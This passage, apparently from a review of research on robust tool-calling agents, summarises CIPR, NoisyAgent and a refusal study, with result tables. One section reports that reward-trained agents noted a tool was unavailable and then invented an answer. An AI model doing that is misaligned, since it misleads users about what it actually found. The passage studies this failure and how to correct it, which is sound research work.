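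Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 single-turn tasks with 13 types of disturbance that did not appear in training. In the hardest ones, the familiar name belongs to a tool that is slower or more expensive than the right one. The table gives accuracy as percentages.

| Training | Names shown in testing | Qwen2.5-3B, undisturbed | Qwen2.5-3B, disturbed | Qwen3.5-4B, undisturbed | Qwen3.5-4B, disturbed |
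|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| ToolRL | original | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| ToolRL | neutral | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| ToolRL with varied tool lists | neutral | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| CIPR | neutral | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

With the smaller model, CIPR beat ordinary ToolRL by 15.5 points on the disturbed tasks. Neutral tool names in testing added 8.9 of those points, training with varied tool lists added 4.7 and the consistency penalty added 1.9. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B, neutral names alone lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while the varied lists added 6.3 and the penalty added 1.0. Each result comes from a single training run, so the penalty's small contribution is the least certain.

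The type of variation also matters. Tajdini and colleagues trained the smaller model with one additional similar tool in each list, but without shuffling or slower or more expensive copies of the right tool. The model then chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came before such a copy, and only 16.5% when it came after. Neutral names had removed one shortcut, but the model had learned another, based on list order. With CIPR's full set of variations, the figures were 60.5% and 46.9%.

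### A possible cost in longer tasks

CIPR looks less successful on $\tau^2$-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's average rewards on the retail tasks, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Undisturbed | Range across three groups of disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 57.3 to 60.5 |
| ToolRL | 66.7 | 63.2 to 65.5 |
| ToolRL with varied tool lists | 58.1 | 53.0 to 59.1 |
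| CIPR | 57.3 | 54.7 to 58.3 |

Tajdini and colleagues emphasise that disturbances reduced CIPR's score the least, but CIPR started about nine points below ToolRL and stayed behind it under every group of disturbances. The margins of error for the undisturbed retail scores range from 4 to 11 points, so chance may explain part of the difference. The agent that trained with varied tool lists but no penalty scored about as low, which suggests that the neutral names or the varied lists lowered CIPR's score, rather than the penalty. Over a long conversation, a name such as "cancel_order" may help an agent keep track of what it has done more than "function_07" would.

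The researchers also applied CIPR to AgentLM-7B, an agent that had learned WebShop from demonstrations. Renaming its two actions to "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. The translation program alone raised the score to 75.7 with no further training, and CIPR training raised it to 81.0. The trained agent scored 76.0 when given "find" and "press" without translation. When the researchers swapped the two original names, so that each name referred to the other action, the agent scored zero before and after training.

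AgentLM-7B's strong performance with neutral identifiers is surprising, because Gu and colleagues had found that the same agent scored only 2.4 when they renamed its actions with meaningless symbols. The effect of renaming evidently depends on details of the new names or the prompt, so a single renaming test may be a misleading measure of what an agent has learned.

### Unclear customers and unreliable tools

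In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) add disturbances to multi-turn training with a method called NoisyAgent. Simulated customers may be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant information. Tools may fail, return incomplete or false results, or include unnecessary details. Training starts without disturbances. They become harder and more frequent whenever the agent's success rate with them comes within five percentage points of its success rate without them, but at most half of the attempts at each task contain them.

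NoisyAgent also compares each attempt at a task only with others of its kind, disturbed or undisturbed. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four undisturbed attempts but only one of four disturbed ones. If all eight attempts shared an average of 0.5, every success would get an advantage of +0.5. With separate averages, the disturbed success gets +0.75 and each undisturbed success gets +0.25, before the usual division by the standard deviation. Training therefore gives more weight to success in difficult conditions, and a disturbed attempt doesn't get a low score just because its conditions were worse.

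Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in six areas of customer service, including retail, air travel and food delivery. The averages below are calculated from their success rates in each area. NoisyAgent builds on ordinary reinforcement learning with GSPO, a method related to GRPO.

| Model | Training | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 0.77 |
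| Qwen3-8B | GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | GSPO | 35.9 | 27.5 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 | 0.85 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved scores with and without disturbances by almost the same proportion, as GRPO on unchanged tasks had done for Singh and colleagues' terminal agents. Only NoisyAgent raised the ratio of disturbed to undisturbed scores. It also slightly improved undisturbed scores, so these results show no trade-off between robustness and undisturbed performance.

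The test disturbances resembled those used in training. Both fall into the broad categories of customer noise and tool noise, and some of the same researchers helped build the benchmark. The results are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar disturbances than ToolRL-DR's improvement on runtime errors is.

NoisyAgent's gains depended largely on mixing training attempts with and without disturbances. On food-delivery tasks with disturbances, Qwen3-8B scored 11.8% without training, 16.0% with GSPO and 21.5% with NoisyAgent. When every training attempt contained disturbances, it scored 13.3%. On tasks without disturbances, this version scored 14.8%, compared with 22.3% for NoisyAgent. Constant disturbances may have made early successes too rare for the agent to learn much from reward.

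In disturbed retail tasks, NoisyAgent reduced the average number of tool calls from 13.9 to 11.4, so it did not simply make the agent retry more. GSPO left the average almost unchanged at 13.7. With NoisyAgent, the agent's replies also became about twice as long. Chen and colleagues suggest that clearer replies reduce the need for further calls, but they did not test this separately. An agent can waste turns in a long conversation by repeating calls, whereas the main problem in AgentRobustBench was often that the agent gave up after one call.

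### Errors that retrying cannot fix

Sometimes the right response to an error is to stop. Lv and colleagues tested whether agents do this by making a necessary tool fail permanently, with no alternative. The untrained model correctly refused to answer in 12.2% of cases. After supervised fine-tuning, it almost never did. The agent trained by reward also rarely refused. It often wrote that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer, whereas the fine-tuned agent ignored the error.

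Lv and colleagues attribute the invented answers to a reward designed as if every problem had a solution. If every training task is solvable, refusing never earns a reward, so GRPO would probably make refusal less likely even if the model could already refuse when appropriate.

Altering 30% of the fine-tuned agent's demonstrations corrected the problem. Some of the altered demonstrations included unexpected tool responses, some had renamed tools, and others ended in a refusal after a permanent failure. The share of correct refusals rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The loss when a familiar tool's description changed fell from 50.4 points to 4.1, and the loss when a response recommended another tool fell from 45.3 to 5.3.

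Each type of demonstration helped mainly with the problem it targeted. When the agent trained only on the demonstrations of unexpected responses, the loss from recommended tools fell to 3.2 points, but it refused correctly in only 1.7% of cases. When it trained only on the refusals, it refused correctly 99.2% of the time but still lost 36.5 points when it had to switch tools. The refusal demonstrations closely resembled the test, and a high refusal rate on impossible tasks doesn't show whether an agent also refuses tasks it could complete. The experiment used only imitation, so it doesn't show whether rewarding refusals would work as well.

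AgentRobustBench gives credit for another correct call after every runtime error, so an agent that always retries can earn the same score as one that retries only when retrying makes sense. Telling them apart would require a test that mixes temporary and permanent failures.

### Which habits helped, and at what cost

The best-supported change from reward training is that agents learn to make another call after one temporary error. There is also fairly good evidence that agents can learn to choose tools by their listed details instead of their names, though much of CIPR's improvement came from hiding the names. Training with unclear customers and unreliable tools improved performance in long conversations, but it is less certain which habit was responsible. So far, only demonstrations have made agents better at refusing after a permanent failure.

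The training that produced these gains did not clearly lower performance on short, undisturbed tasks. Developers may not need to disturb every training example. A version of ToolRL-DR that kept half of its examples undisturbed scored 65.8% on undisturbed tasks and 42.6% after runtime errors, about the same as the fully disturbed version. On longer undisturbed tasks, NoisyAgent slightly improved performance, while CIPR may have lowered it by about nine points in retail.
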